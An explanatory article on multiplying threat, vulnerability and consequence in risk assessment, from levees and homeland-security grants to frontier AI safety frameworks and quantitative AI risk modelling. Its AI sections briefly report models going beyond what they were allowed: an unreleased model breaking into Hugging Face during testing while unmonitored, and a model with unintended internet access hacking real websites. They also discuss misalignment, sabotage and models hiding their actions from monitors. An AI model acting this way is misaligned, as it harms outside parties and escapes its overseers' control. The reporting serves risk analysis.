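# Multiplying threat by vulnerability in frontier AI risk assessment

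## The formula Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence is a formula for estimating how much harm to expect from attacks or natural disasters. Threat is the probability or yearly frequency of an attempted attack. Vulnerability is the probability that an attempted attack succeeds. Consequence is the harm that a successful attack does, in lives or money. Engineers used the formula for floods long before the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) adopted it for terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Some researchers now multiply the same kinds of quantities to estimate how much harm people could do by misusing advanced AI models. Most AI companies' safety policies rely instead on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger required safeguards.

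Homeland security officials adopted the formula to help decide where to direct limited protection. The distribution of federal grants for state homeland security in fiscal year 2004 looked odd to many Americans. Wyoming received about $28.34 per resident, compared with $4.10 for New York and $3.73 for California, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Homeland Security’s Risk Assessment Methodology* (2007). In summer 2004, the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the 2001 attacks, urged Congress to distribute such money strictly by risk and vulnerability. That required a common scale for very different targets, which the formula provides by expressing risk as an amount of harm per year.

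### A flood behind a levee

The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) breaks a flood assessment into four steps, which correspond to the formula's three terms. The threat is the river's discharge, the volume of water flowing past per second. The vulnerability covers two steps, how high the water stands for a given discharge and whether the levee withstands water of that height. The consequence is the direct economic loss to buildings on the flood plain.

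Suppose a river has a 0.01 probability of a very large flow in any year. During such a flow, the water has a 0.8 chance of reaching the upper part of the levee, and the levee fails half the time when the water gets that high. At lower levels, it always holds. The vulnerability is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If a breach does $500 million of damage on average, the risk is 0.01 × 0.4 × $500 million, or $2 million a year.

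That figure is the expected harm, the average harm over all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A breach that happens about once in 250 years and costs hundreds of millions of dollars has the same expected harm as burst pipes that cost a town $2 million every year. In *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005), Henry Willis and colleagues at RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, acknowledge that an average can misrepresent rare and extreme events. They use it anyway, partly because it is simple and partly because estimates of the extremes depend heavily on assumptions when the historical record is thin.

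The assumption that the levee always holds at lower water levels can also be wrong. When Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, the storm surge rose over some of the city's levees and flood walls, as their designers knew a big enough surge would. Other sections collapsed at water levels below the ones they were built for, because the soil under them was weaker than the engineers had expected.

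### When the product is exact

The 0.4 in the example is a conditional probability: the chance of one event given that another has happened. It is not the chance that the levee fails this year (that is 0.004) but the chance that it fails if the large flow arrives. The chain rule of probability states that the chance of two events both happening equals the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first, and the rule extends to as many steps as one likes. RAND applies the same rule to terrorism. Let A stand for an attempted attack, D for the attack doing damage, P for probability, E for expected value and the upright bar for "given". RAND's formula is then:

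Risk = P(A) × P(D | A) × E(harm | A and D)

Written this way, the formula is an identity. Unattempted and failed attacks add nothing to the average damage, and the three terms account for all the damage from successful ones. The factors can be related, as long as each is conditional on the ones before it.

The *Risk Lexicon* (DHS, 2010) gives a security example with the same structure. Someone attempts an attack with probability 0.05, guards fail to stop it with probability 0.1, and security equipment fails to stop it with probability 0.3. The probability of a successful attack is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0015. The overall failure rates can be multiplied here because the lexicon stipulates that the guards' success is independent of the equipment's. If the two shared a weakness, such as a control room that an intruder could disable, the third number would have to be the equipment's failure rate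 when the guards have already failed.

Trouble starts when analysts estimate each factor as an average of its own and multiply the averages. Add a smaller and more common flood to the example:

| Flood | Probability per year | Chance the levee fails | Damage if it fails | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.04 | 0.025 | $100 million | $0.1 million |
| Larger | 0.01 | 0.4 | $500 million | $2.0 million |
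| Both | 0.05 | | | $2.1 million |

Now suppose three teams each report one number. The hydrologists report 0.05 floods a year. The levee engineers report that the levee fails in 10% of floods, which is correct as an average over both kinds. The economists also average over all floods and report that a breach would cost $180 million. The product of the three is $0.9 million a year, less than half the true figure of $2.1 million. It is too low because the economists' average gives the smaller flood four-fifths of the weight, although that flood causes only one breach in five. The product therefore leaves out the tendency of levee failure and heavy damage to occur together (their covariance). If the economists had averaged only over floods that breach the levee, they would have reported $420 million, and the product would have been correct, since 0.05 × 0.1 × $420 million = $2.1 million.

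This mistake can happen in practice. The National Research Council found that DHS's separate studies of threat, vulnerability and consequence were very hard to combine because they often rested on different assumptions and served different purposes.

The factors can also be defined differently, as long as their definitions remain consistent with each other. *Critical Asset and Portfolio Risk Analysis* (Ayyub, McGill and Kaminskiy, 2007) defines consequence as the greatest credible loss and vulnerability as the fraction of that loss to expect once the hazard strikes. If the worst credible breach in the example costs $1 billion and the average one costs half as much, vulnerability to the larger flood is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the risk is again 0.01 × 0.2 × $1 billion = $2 million. An analyst who combined the worst-case loss from this method with the 0.4 from the other would get $4 million.

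### From rivers and reactors to homeland security

The National Research Council traces the formula to nineteenth-century forecasts of flood risk on the Thames, perhaps its earliest use. In other fields the practice is called probabilistic risk assessment, which means breaking an accident into steps, giving each step a probability and combining the probabilities. It became a standard tool of nuclear engineering. For natural hazards, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency offers free software that combines the frequency of earthquakes, floods and hurricanes with records of the buildings exposed to them.

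The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) brought the method into security. Its committees had years of practice with probabilistic risk assessment for nuclear plants, pressure vessels and pipelines. In 2002 more than a hundred senior executives attended a White House conference on protecting the country's infrastructure. *All-Hazards Risk and Resilience* (2009), published by ASME's research subsidiary, ASME-ITI, reports that they most wanted a consistent way to compare risks within and between industries. ASME responded with Risk Analysis and Management for Critical Asset Protection (RAMCAP).

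In RAMCAP, the staff of a facility such as a dam or refinery follow seven steps. They identify the critical assets, match them with threats from a standard list, estimate the damage each threat could do, estimate the chance that it would succeed, estimate how likely it is to occur, multiply the three estimates, and compare ways to reduce the resulting risk. *Risk Analysis and Management for Critical Asset Protection (RAMCAP)*, an entry from the US infrastructure security agency CISA, puts the standard list at forty-one scenarios and describes the aim as averting the "worst reasonable consequences" of losing an asset. If a user enters that worst reasonable damage as the consequence, without adjusting the vulnerability as Ayyub and colleagues do, the product will overstate the expected harm.

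*A Regional Resilience/Security Analysis Process for the Nation's Critical Infrastructure Systems* (Brashear, Meisinger and colleagues, 2011) defines risk in RAMCAP as an expected value, the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence. For a natural hazard, threat is the historical frequency of the event. For terrorism, it is a judgement about an adversary's intentions and capability, and about how attractive the target looks compared with others. The paper recounts that risk professionals approved of the first draft of RAMCAP but people at the facilities found it too complex, so ASME simplified it until on-site staff could do the work themselves. Guides for nuclear power, chemical plants, dams and other sectors followed, as did a national standard for water systems in 2010. *Empirical Risk Analysis Methodology for Adversarial Threats against Critical Infrastructure* observes that American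 water-sector standards are still based on the product, and traces the methods back to the nuclear industry.

DHS's grant programmes adopted the formula in stages, according to the Congressional Research Service. Up to fiscal year 2003 the government in effect treated population as risk. For 2004 and 2005 DHS added up scores for threat, critical infrastructure and population density. RAND notes that the $675 million programme for cities in 2004 reportedly gave population a weight of nine, infrastructure six and threat three. DHS switched from adding to multiplying for 2006, under Secretary Michael Chertoff. A year later it had difficulty telling one area's vulnerability from another's and in effect set vulnerability to one everywhere, which amounts to assuming that every attempted attack succeeds. It also published weights of 20% for threat and 80% for the other components combined. Percentage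 weights are normally used in sums, so it is unclear how closely the grant calculations followed the announced formula.

### What floods have that attacks may lack

The product works for floods partly because there is a record of past events. Hydrologists can count how often a river has exceeded a given flow and turn the count into a yearly probability. Measurements covering 50 to 100 years reveal little about a thousand-year flood, so geologists extend the record with traces that ancient floods left in the landscape. Deaths are harder to model than flows, since only about twenty river floods in the United States since 1900 have killed ten or more people. The National Research Council reports that risk estimates are commonly uncertain by a factor of three to ten or more, even in mature fields. But analysts can state that uncertainty and check their predictions against the next flood. The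 council judged DHS's models of natural hazards to be near the state of the art.

The river also does not react to the levee. DHS calls such risks non-adaptive because their physical causes do not change in response to protective measures. An analyst can therefore change one factor and leave the others alone. If engineers strengthen the levee so that it fails in 20% of large floods rather than 40%, the probability of a large flood stays at 0.01 a year, and the expected harm from large floods falls from $2 million to $1 million.

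People may react to flood protection even though rivers do not. The council's flood table lists, among the deeper uncertainties, that better protection encourages building on the flood plain. If developers respond to the stronger levee by building until a breach would cost $1 billion, the expected harm rises back to $2 million a year, its level before the levee was strengthened. For floods this feedback is slow, and planners can watch it happen.

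Neither feature can safely be assumed to hold for deliberate attacks. Ayyub and colleagues point out that climate and geology change slowly over the period that most security decisions cover, so past rates remain a fair guide to natural hazards, but a building that nobody has ever attacked may still be a plausible target. Norman Rasmussen, who led the best-known early study of reactor accidents, cautioned in 1976 that the study had treated failures as basically random, and he thought this assumption was surely invalid for deliberate human action. The council's review accepted the product for floods but judged it inadequate for calculating the risk of terrorism.

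### Three uses of a risk number

People use the formula's result to estimate total risk, rank risks and choose defences. A method can work well for one of these purposes and fail for another.

An insurer setting a premium or a government deciding how much to spend on flood protection needs what DHS calls absolute risk, a level in standard units that can be interpreted without comparing it to other risks. An estimated total that is ten times too high is useless for these decisions.

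The same estimate might be good enough for ranking, which needs only the right order. The lexicon gives the example of three biological agents with expected deaths of 10,000, 7,000 and 3,000, or 50%, 35% and 15% of the total. If every figure were ten times too high, the shares would not change. But if the errors differed from one agent to the next, even modest ones could swap the first two.

Choosing between defences requires a different quantity, which is how much each measure would reduce the risk. RAND illustrates this with New York and Des Moines, Iowa. Suppose that expected harm is $100 million a year in New York and $5 million in Des Moines. If a further $1 million of security would cut New York's risk by 0.5% and Des Moines's by 20%, the money would prevent $500,000 of harm a year in New York or $1 million in Des Moines. New York is correctly ranked as the higher risk, but spending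 the money there would prevent only half as much harm. Willis and colleagues still recommended dividing funds roughly in proportion to risk for the time being, because nobody had good data on what the measures achieved and because places at higher risk probably offer more chances to reduce it. That is a reasonable stopgap, though it depends on the second assumption, which is uncertain.

Some risk scores cannot support any of these uses. DHS officials showed the National Research Council an index for downtown Chicago, calculated from made-up data, that rose from 52.48 to 68.78 after security improvements. They described this as a 31.06% decrease in vulnerability. The council could not tell whether this meant a 31% fall in expected yearly losses, in casualties, or in something else, and it noted that a 20% error in each figure would be enough to reverse the comparison.

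*Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008), which draws its examples from RAMCAP, lists the formula's failures separately in much the same way. Cox argues that risks estimated with the formula may not add up to a meaningful total, and that risk scores alone do not show how best to divide a defensive budget.

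## How frontier AI frameworks combine capability, threat actors and exposure

Companies and governments that assess frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) rarely use the words threat, vulnerability and consequence, but the quantities they discuss can be matched to those terms. The threat comes from threat actors, which are people, groups or states that might attempt an attack with a model's help or, in some frameworks, the model itself. Analysts often sort human actors into tiers by skill and resources, such as novices and state programmes.

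Vulnerability depends on the model's capability, because a more capable model can give an actor more uplift (an increase in the ability to cause harm). It also depends on the developer's safeguards, which may keep the actor from getting that uplift, and on defences outside the developer's control, such as a hospital's network security. Unlike the levee engineers in the flood example, who could inspect what they were protecting, an AI company mostly inspects the tool an attacker would use.

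Exposure, the extent to which would-be attackers can access and use a model, affects both threat and vulnerability. Wider access makes attacks more likely to succeed when people would have attempted them anyway, and it may also persuade others to try. In the hypothetical example below, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.001 without a model's help and 0.01 with it.

| Release condition | Attempts per year | Share of attempts with the model's help | Average chance of success | Successful attacks per year |
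|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 20 | 0% | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Public service with safeguards | 20 | 25% | 0.00325 | 0.065 |
| Downloadable weights | 30 | 100% | 0.01 | 0.3 |

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The last two rows describe the same model with the same capability, but the downloadable version leads to more than four times as many successful attacks. A framework that starts from capability therefore has to account for exposure at a later step.

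### OpenAI's capability thresholds

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts from capability. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It uses consequence as a cut-off, counting a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI sets two capability thresholds in each area. A model at the "High" threshold significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" threshold opens a new kind of route and needs safeguards during development as well.

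OpenAI includes the threat actor in its biological and chemical thresholds. A model reaches High if it gives "novice" actors (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than unlimited access to the tools of 2021 would. A model reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or can complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. The High threshold for cyberattacks does not specify an actor. A model reaches it by removing the bottlenecks that keep attackers from operating at scale.

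When a framework names a threat actor, evaluators know whose chances of success to examine, but not how many such actors exist or how often they try. Suppose a model raises the success rate of 20 novice groups from 0.001 to 0.01 and that of two expert teams from 0.2 to 0.3, and each group and team makes one attempt a year. The novices' success rate rises tenfold and the experts' by half, but the expected number of successful attacks a year rises by 0.18 for the novices and 0.2 for the experts. A threshold written only for novices would miss the larger increase. OpenAI describes the risk at its High biological threshold as a rise in the "likelihood and frequency" of attacks by non-state actors, but it doesn't quantify either.

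OpenAI considers exposure both when it tests a model and when it assesses safeguards. It matches its tests to the access it expects attackers to have, so if it plans to release the weights, its testers should retrain the model as an attacker could. A major change in release conditions can also require a new assessment of an existing model. For safeguards, OpenAI may argue that a model refuses harmful requests even when users try to trick it, that monitoring will catch misuse before the harm grows too large, or that the people with access will not misuse it. Refusals lower vulnerability, vetting users lowers the threat, and monitoring can reduce both the chance that misuse succeeds and the scale of harm.

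An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then judges whether the remaining risk is low enough. It considers the model's capability, the ways it could lead to harm, the strength of the safeguards and the risk that other companies' models already pose. The framework has no formula for combining these four factors. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

### Estimates of probability without a formula

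OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It defines severe harm much more broadly, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. OpenAI reports that it estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. It is still developing a method for harmful manipulation.

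Those estimates accompany a set of capability tiers. The second tier for biological and chemical weapons repeats the "novice" wording. A model reaches the second tier for cyberattacks by giving "small organizations" substantial uplift, whereas the matching threshold in the Preparedness Framework does not specify an actor. OpenAI considers the scale and probability of the remaining harm and adds safety margins, but it decides by "holistic judgment" whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI gives no rule for combining probability and severity into one figure.

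The safety and security chapter of the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, allows companies to multiply probability by severity or to weigh the two by judgement. Companies that follow it model how a severe harm could come about and estimate its probability and severity. The estimate may be a number, a range or a verbal rating such as "moderate". To decide whether a risk is acceptable, companies define tiers based mainly on model capabilities, and they may add risk estimates to the definitions.

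### A threshold in use

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in August 2026 shows how a capability threshold works in practice. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches that threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level.

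OpenAI did not need to know how many people would attack with Astra, or how often, to reach this conclusion. It also acted before release, when no outside attacker could use the model. Under the product formula, outside misuse would then have added almost nothing to the risk, apart from the chance that someone stole the weights.

A model kept inside a company still creates some exposure. In a separate incident, another unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that monitoring was not running on that model because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. An analyst who treated capability and safeguards as separate factors would have missed that underestimating one had weakened the other.

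OpenAI has since made a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which requires about 20% more computing. Capability thresholds can justify this requirement, but they do not show how much harm the monitoring prevents. A company would need to know that to compare monitoring with other uses of the same money. OpenAI also said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had matched safeguards to levels of exposure: isolated environments during research, close monitoring for internal use, and protection against large-scale misuse after release.

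### Google DeepMind's capability levels

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also separates capability from exposure. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines the framework's Critical Capability Levels as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without measures to reduce it. The definition excludes safeguards, so the company considers them only later, when it decides whether to release the model. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added Tracked Capability Levels to catch less extreme risks earlier.

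The framework's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerns uplift to "low to medium resourced" actors. That is a wider group than OpenAI's novices, since an actor with a moderate budget may employ trained scientists. The two companies could therefore agree on what a model can do and still disagree on whether it has crossed the threshold.

Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation is worded more like the product formula. It covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, reasonably resulting in "additional expected harm at severe scale". The product formula calculates expected harm, so the threshold, taken literally, would require estimates of how many people would attempt such manipulation, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. Flynn and colleagues describe broad assessments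 and explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable, but they do not describe such a calculation.

Before Google DeepMind publicly releases a model that has reached a relevant capability level, its staff must prepare a safety case, a detailed argument that they have reduced the risk to a manageable level. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, the company now also requires a safety case before large-scale internal use, because such a model could cause harm through the company's own work.

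### Anthropic's thresholds and Risk Reports

Anthropic used to tie its decisions to thresholds more strictly. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the first Responsible Scaling Policy matched capability levels to required safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

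Anthropic loosened that link in February 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists capability thresholds with two sets of measures, those Anthropic plans to take and those it recommends for the whole industry. The company argues that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, in effect since July 8, as the latest on December 2.

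The table above illustrates that argument. If another company had already released an equally capable model with downloadable weights, there would be 0.3 successful attacks a year whatever Anthropic did. The risk added by Anthropic's own model, its marginal risk, could be close to zero even though the total was high. Anthropic promises to acknowledge high total risk in such cases. OpenAI also allows itself to adjust its safeguards in response to a less careful competitor, provided this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and its own safeguards remain stronger than the competitor's.

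Anthropic describes its actors in more detail than OpenAI does. Its first weapons threshold concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Its threshold for novel weapons assumes a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading programmes. A model crosses this threshold if it can replace one of the few hundred or so specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. OpenAI's Critical threshold assumes the actor is already an expert. A model that could help such an expert but not replace one might therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons.

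Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly uplift well-resourced actors. A yes-or-no threshold leaves out both the doubt and the uplift, whereas the product formula could count the uplift in full if assessors could estimate it.

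The policy addresses exposure through the safeguards it calls for. For known weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong case that neither use of their products nor theft of their model weights will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. For more dangerous capabilities, the case must also cover better-resourced attackers.

Anthropic brings these considerations together in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report covers the risk that remains after safeguards and assesses whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic (2026) introduced them as reports that "quantify risk", but the first, Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), gave its conclusions in words. It rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel ones low, "with substantial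 uncertainty".

The February report uses expected harm to choose which threats to study. One of these is sabotage by an AI model, which could make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic reasons that if sabotage raised the probability of such a catastrophe by half, the expected harm from sabotage would be about half that of the catastrophe. For example, if the probability rose from 2% to 3%, the added expected harm would be 1% of the loss, half the original 2%. This calculation multiplies probability by harm, though Anthropic offers it as an illustration, not an estimate.

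Verbal ratings are hard for outsiders to check. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research. It concluded that the report did not adequately support its rating of "very low" and found significant problems with the rigour of the argument.

A rating can also be wrong because of a mistaken assumption about exposure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against helping with biological weapons were not running on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic issued its February rating during that period, and even a perfect measurement of the models' capability would not have revealed the gap.

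### Anthropic's product for misalignment

In one part of its next report, Anthropic did write risk as a product. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers misalignment, which roughly means that a model's internal reasoning is unethical, illegal or contrary to the principles Anthropic set for it. Here the threat actor is the model. Anthropic defines the risk as the expected catastrophic harm from misalignment that safeguards fail to prevent. For harm that arises without anyone intending it and follows one of eight listed pathways, it distinguishes three sources:

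- misalignment that Anthropic has reason to think exists;
- unknown, severe misalignment that appears across many situations;
- unknown, severe misalignment that appears only in particular situations.

For each source, the risk is:

Risk = P(misalignment occurs) × E(harm | it occurs) × share of harm not prevented

Adding the three gives the total for the eight pathways. The first factor resembles threat, the middle one is consequence before safeguards, and the last resembles vulnerability. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi accepts the formula as an accounting identity but doubts that anyone can measure its terms.

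The identity also requires the last factor to be the share of harm that gets past safeguards, rather than the share of incidents. Suppose two incidents are equally likely, one doing $10 million of damage and the other $90 million, and monitoring stops only the smaller one. The average damage is $50 million before safeguards and $45 million after, because 90% of the damage gets through. Multiplying $50 million by the share of incidents that get through, one half, would give only $25 million.

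Anthropic estimates the terms in words. It considers unknown misalignment across many situations very unlikely, and thinks safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent the resulting harm. It judges expected harm from the other two sources to be low and likely to be prevented. These phrases cannot be multiplied precisely. If one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in 10,000, their results will differ by a factor of a hundred.

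Several of these judgements also assume that the models are not good at hiding their actions. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this assumption were wrong. There is some reason to doubt the monitoring in particular. thezvi points out that in one of Anthropic's own evaluations the model had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when it searched its past records after the events at OpenAI. thezvi also doubts that the eight pathways cover everything important. Harm outside them is not included in this product, but Anthropic discusses it separately and judges it to be low.

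Anthropic's argument pointed to "very low" risk, but the company chose a final rating of "low" because it had become less certain. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents for the change. The adjustment was sensible, but it means that even here the final rating depended on judgement and did not come directly from multiplying threat by vulnerability.

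### Decompositions from outside the companies

The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, uses similar factors. It describes dangerous situations in terms of the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability. The environment corresponds roughly to exposure, so exposure is part of the analysis from the start. The response then depends on two kinds of limit, "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risk. These divide models into a green zone for ordinary deployment, a yellow zone for controlled deployment with stronger safeguards, and a red zone in which developers should suspend development or deployment.

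*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) stays closer to nuclear engineering. Assessors trace pathways from features of an AI system, such as its capabilities and the tools it can use, to harm in society. They break the probability of harm into factors, place likelihood and severity in broad bands, and record their evidence and assumptions. The chain rule applies here too. Bands make estimates easier when data are scarce, but they leave the result with a wide range. If the lowest and highest plausible values of each of three factors differ tenfold, their product can vary a thousandfold.

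### Which frameworks multiply

| Framework | Actors | How the estimates are combined |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Novices and experts for biological weapons; often unnamed for cyberattacks | Capability threshold, then judgement |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Novices, experts, small organisations, the model itself | Capability tiers and estimates of probability and severity, then judgement |
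| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Low to medium resourced actors for weapons | Capability threshold, then a decision on acceptability |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | People with basic training, well-resourced teams, the model itself | Capability threshold, then judgement in Risk Reports |
| Anthropic, August Risk Report on misalignment | The model itself | Product of three factors in words, then judgement |
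| EU Code of Practice | Left to the company | Any suitable method of estimation, then capability tiers |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Threat source, described for each scenario | Yellow and red lines |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Described for each pathway | Probability factors and severity bands |

Objections to multiplication therefore apply most directly to methods like that of Wisakanto and colleagues, and to the numerical models of AI-enabled cyber harm from the research groups SaferAI and CeSIA. They also apply to Anthropic's misalignment argument, although a critic would have to supply the numbers. They do not apply to the thresholds, because checking whether a model can help a novice make a weapon involves no multiplication.

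Thresholds still depend on assumptions about attackers, which companies make when they define the thresholds. If OpenAI expects novices and a well-funded group appears instead, the error will be a test that measured help to the wrong people rather than a miscalculated probability.

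## The case for multiplying the factors

A company can apply a capability threshold without estimating how much harm its model is likely to do. Writing for SaferAI in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) see this as the main gap in current AI safety policies. They argue that capability is only a source of risk, and that the harm also depends on who attacks, which targets they choose and what has to go right for the attack to succeed.

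Their alternative is the product formula with the threat term split into the number of actors and the attempts each makes per year. They multiply these by the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. Supporters of the formula, in both AI and homeland security, argue roughly that people can answer several narrow questions better than one broad one, and that each narrow question can draw on its own kind of evidence. Multiplying the answers gives a total, and they consider even a rough total more useful than one that nobody has stated.

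### Splitting a hard question

Few people could say how much damage criminals will do to small businesses next year with the help of a particular AI model, but someone who investigates such attacks might have a good idea of how often an intruder who gets into a network goes on to take control of it. Murray and colleagues argue that a single broad estimate is less accurate because experts have to weigh many things at once. Splitting the question into steps also shows which steps stop attackers most often, and so where better defences or further research might help most.

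Whether splitting makes the total more accurate depends on how the errors combine. Suppose experts are typically wrong by a factor of ten when they guess the total directly, but only by a factor of two when they estimate each of four separate factors. If those four errors are independent, they will tend to partly cancel, and the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about four. If all four are in the same direction, perhaps because the experts overrate AI in general, the product will be wrong by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16, which is worse than the direct guess.

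Finer splitting has other costs, which Murray and colleagues set out themselves. Experts may know roughly how often government hackers get into a network without knowing how they do it. If analysts ask about each method separately, they will leave out methods that nobody thought of, though the experts' overall impression might have allowed for them. Different experts may also picture different attacks, as in this invented example:

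| | Chance of getting in | Chance of then staying undetected | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert, picturing emails that trick employees | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Second expert, picturing a stolen administrator's password | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Product of the average answers | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

Both experts believe the attack succeeds 8% of the time, but multiplying their average answers gives 20%. That figure describes an attack neither of them had in mind. Murray and colleagues warn that combined estimates may not represent "any coherent real-world scenario". They reduce this problem by taking all the factors from one expert at a time, so they would multiply 0.8 by 0.1 and never 0.45 by 0.45. This doesn't help if a single expert pictures a different attack for each question.

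They also have rules for when to stop splitting. Analysts should leave a step whole if they have data on how often it succeeds but not on how attackers manage it. They should leave out steps an attack doesn't need, and avoid counting the same obstacle twice. If antivirus software stops half of all attacks and an analyst includes it in two steps, the estimated chance of success falls to a quarter when it should be a half. Even with these rules, a single model can take specialists up to a month of part-time work.

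### Different evidence for each part

The factors require different expertise. To assess threat, RAND relies on intelligence, history and expert judgement, which support only crude estimates. Engineers can study vulnerability with the methods they use for spacecraft and nuclear reactors. To estimate consequences, analysts can use models of natural disasters and weapons effects. RAND gives the example of a chemical sprayed over a crowded beach. The droplets could injure or kill many more people on a humid day with the wind blowing over the beach than on a hot, dry day with the wind blowing out to sea, when they evaporate quickly and drift away from the crowd. A specialist can estimate this harm without knowing anything about terrorists' plans.

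*Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection* (McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy, 2007) breaks vulnerability into further factors. To stop an attack, guards must detect the intruder, arrive in time and win the confrontation. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, each given success at the step before, the guards succeed with probability 0.36 and fail with probability 0.64. If an intruder who gets past them carries out the attack half the time, the vulnerability is 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.32. Analysts can get such numbers from computer simulations of the site or from people who know its defences.

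When analysts multiply the factors to estimate total risk, good evidence on one factor cannot make up for poor evidence on another. If they know the vulnerability to within 10% but the threat only to within a factor of ten, the total is uncertain by at least a factor of ten. RAND considers threat probably the most uncertain of the three factors.

An uncertain threat estimate matters less when the analyst is judging how much a defence would reduce risk. If better detection halves the vulnerability from 0.32 to 0.16, it halves the risk from that kind of attack whether there is one attempt a year or one a century, provided that attackers don't change their plans in response. The analyst still needs an estimate of the threat to decide whether the improvement is worth its cost.

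### A rough total or none

A total puts different targets on a common scale. RAND gives the example of an airport and an electrical substation, both of which analysts could rate by the injuries they expect from explosives each year. Adding such figures together takes more care, because a nuclear attack on a city would change the risk to every other target in the damaged area, and a simple sum could count the same losses twice. The formula also doesn't settle how to weigh deaths against money. A business district and an oil refinery might face equal economic losses but very different numbers of deaths, and officials have to decide which matters more.

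RAND also tested whether a detailed calculation works better than a simple substitute. The researchers compared three ways of estimating each city's share of the risk: population, reportedly the heaviest factor in DHS's 2004 grants to cities; density-weighted population, which gives more weight to crowded cities; and expected deaths, taken from a model by Risk Management Solutions, a company that serves insurers. They simulated cases in which the true risks differed from the company's figures by up to a factor of ten, and measured how badly each method underestimated the cities' shares. Expected deaths did best, density-weighted population came fairly close, and population alone was little better than assigning shares at random.

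The test favoured the detailed model, because the simulated risks were variations on that model's own results. Regardless of the test, though, density-weighted population stays the same when a city improves its security or when intelligence agencies learn of a new plot. RAND therefore thought this measure acceptable for dividing money over long periods but not for judging particular defences.

Barry Ezell and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), defend the total more modestly, calling expected consequences a useful first approximation of risk. They treat every probability as conditional on what analysts currently know, so analysts should revise a 5% chance of attack when the evidence changes. Cox and the operations researcher Gerald Brown later objected that attackers act on information the analyst does not have.

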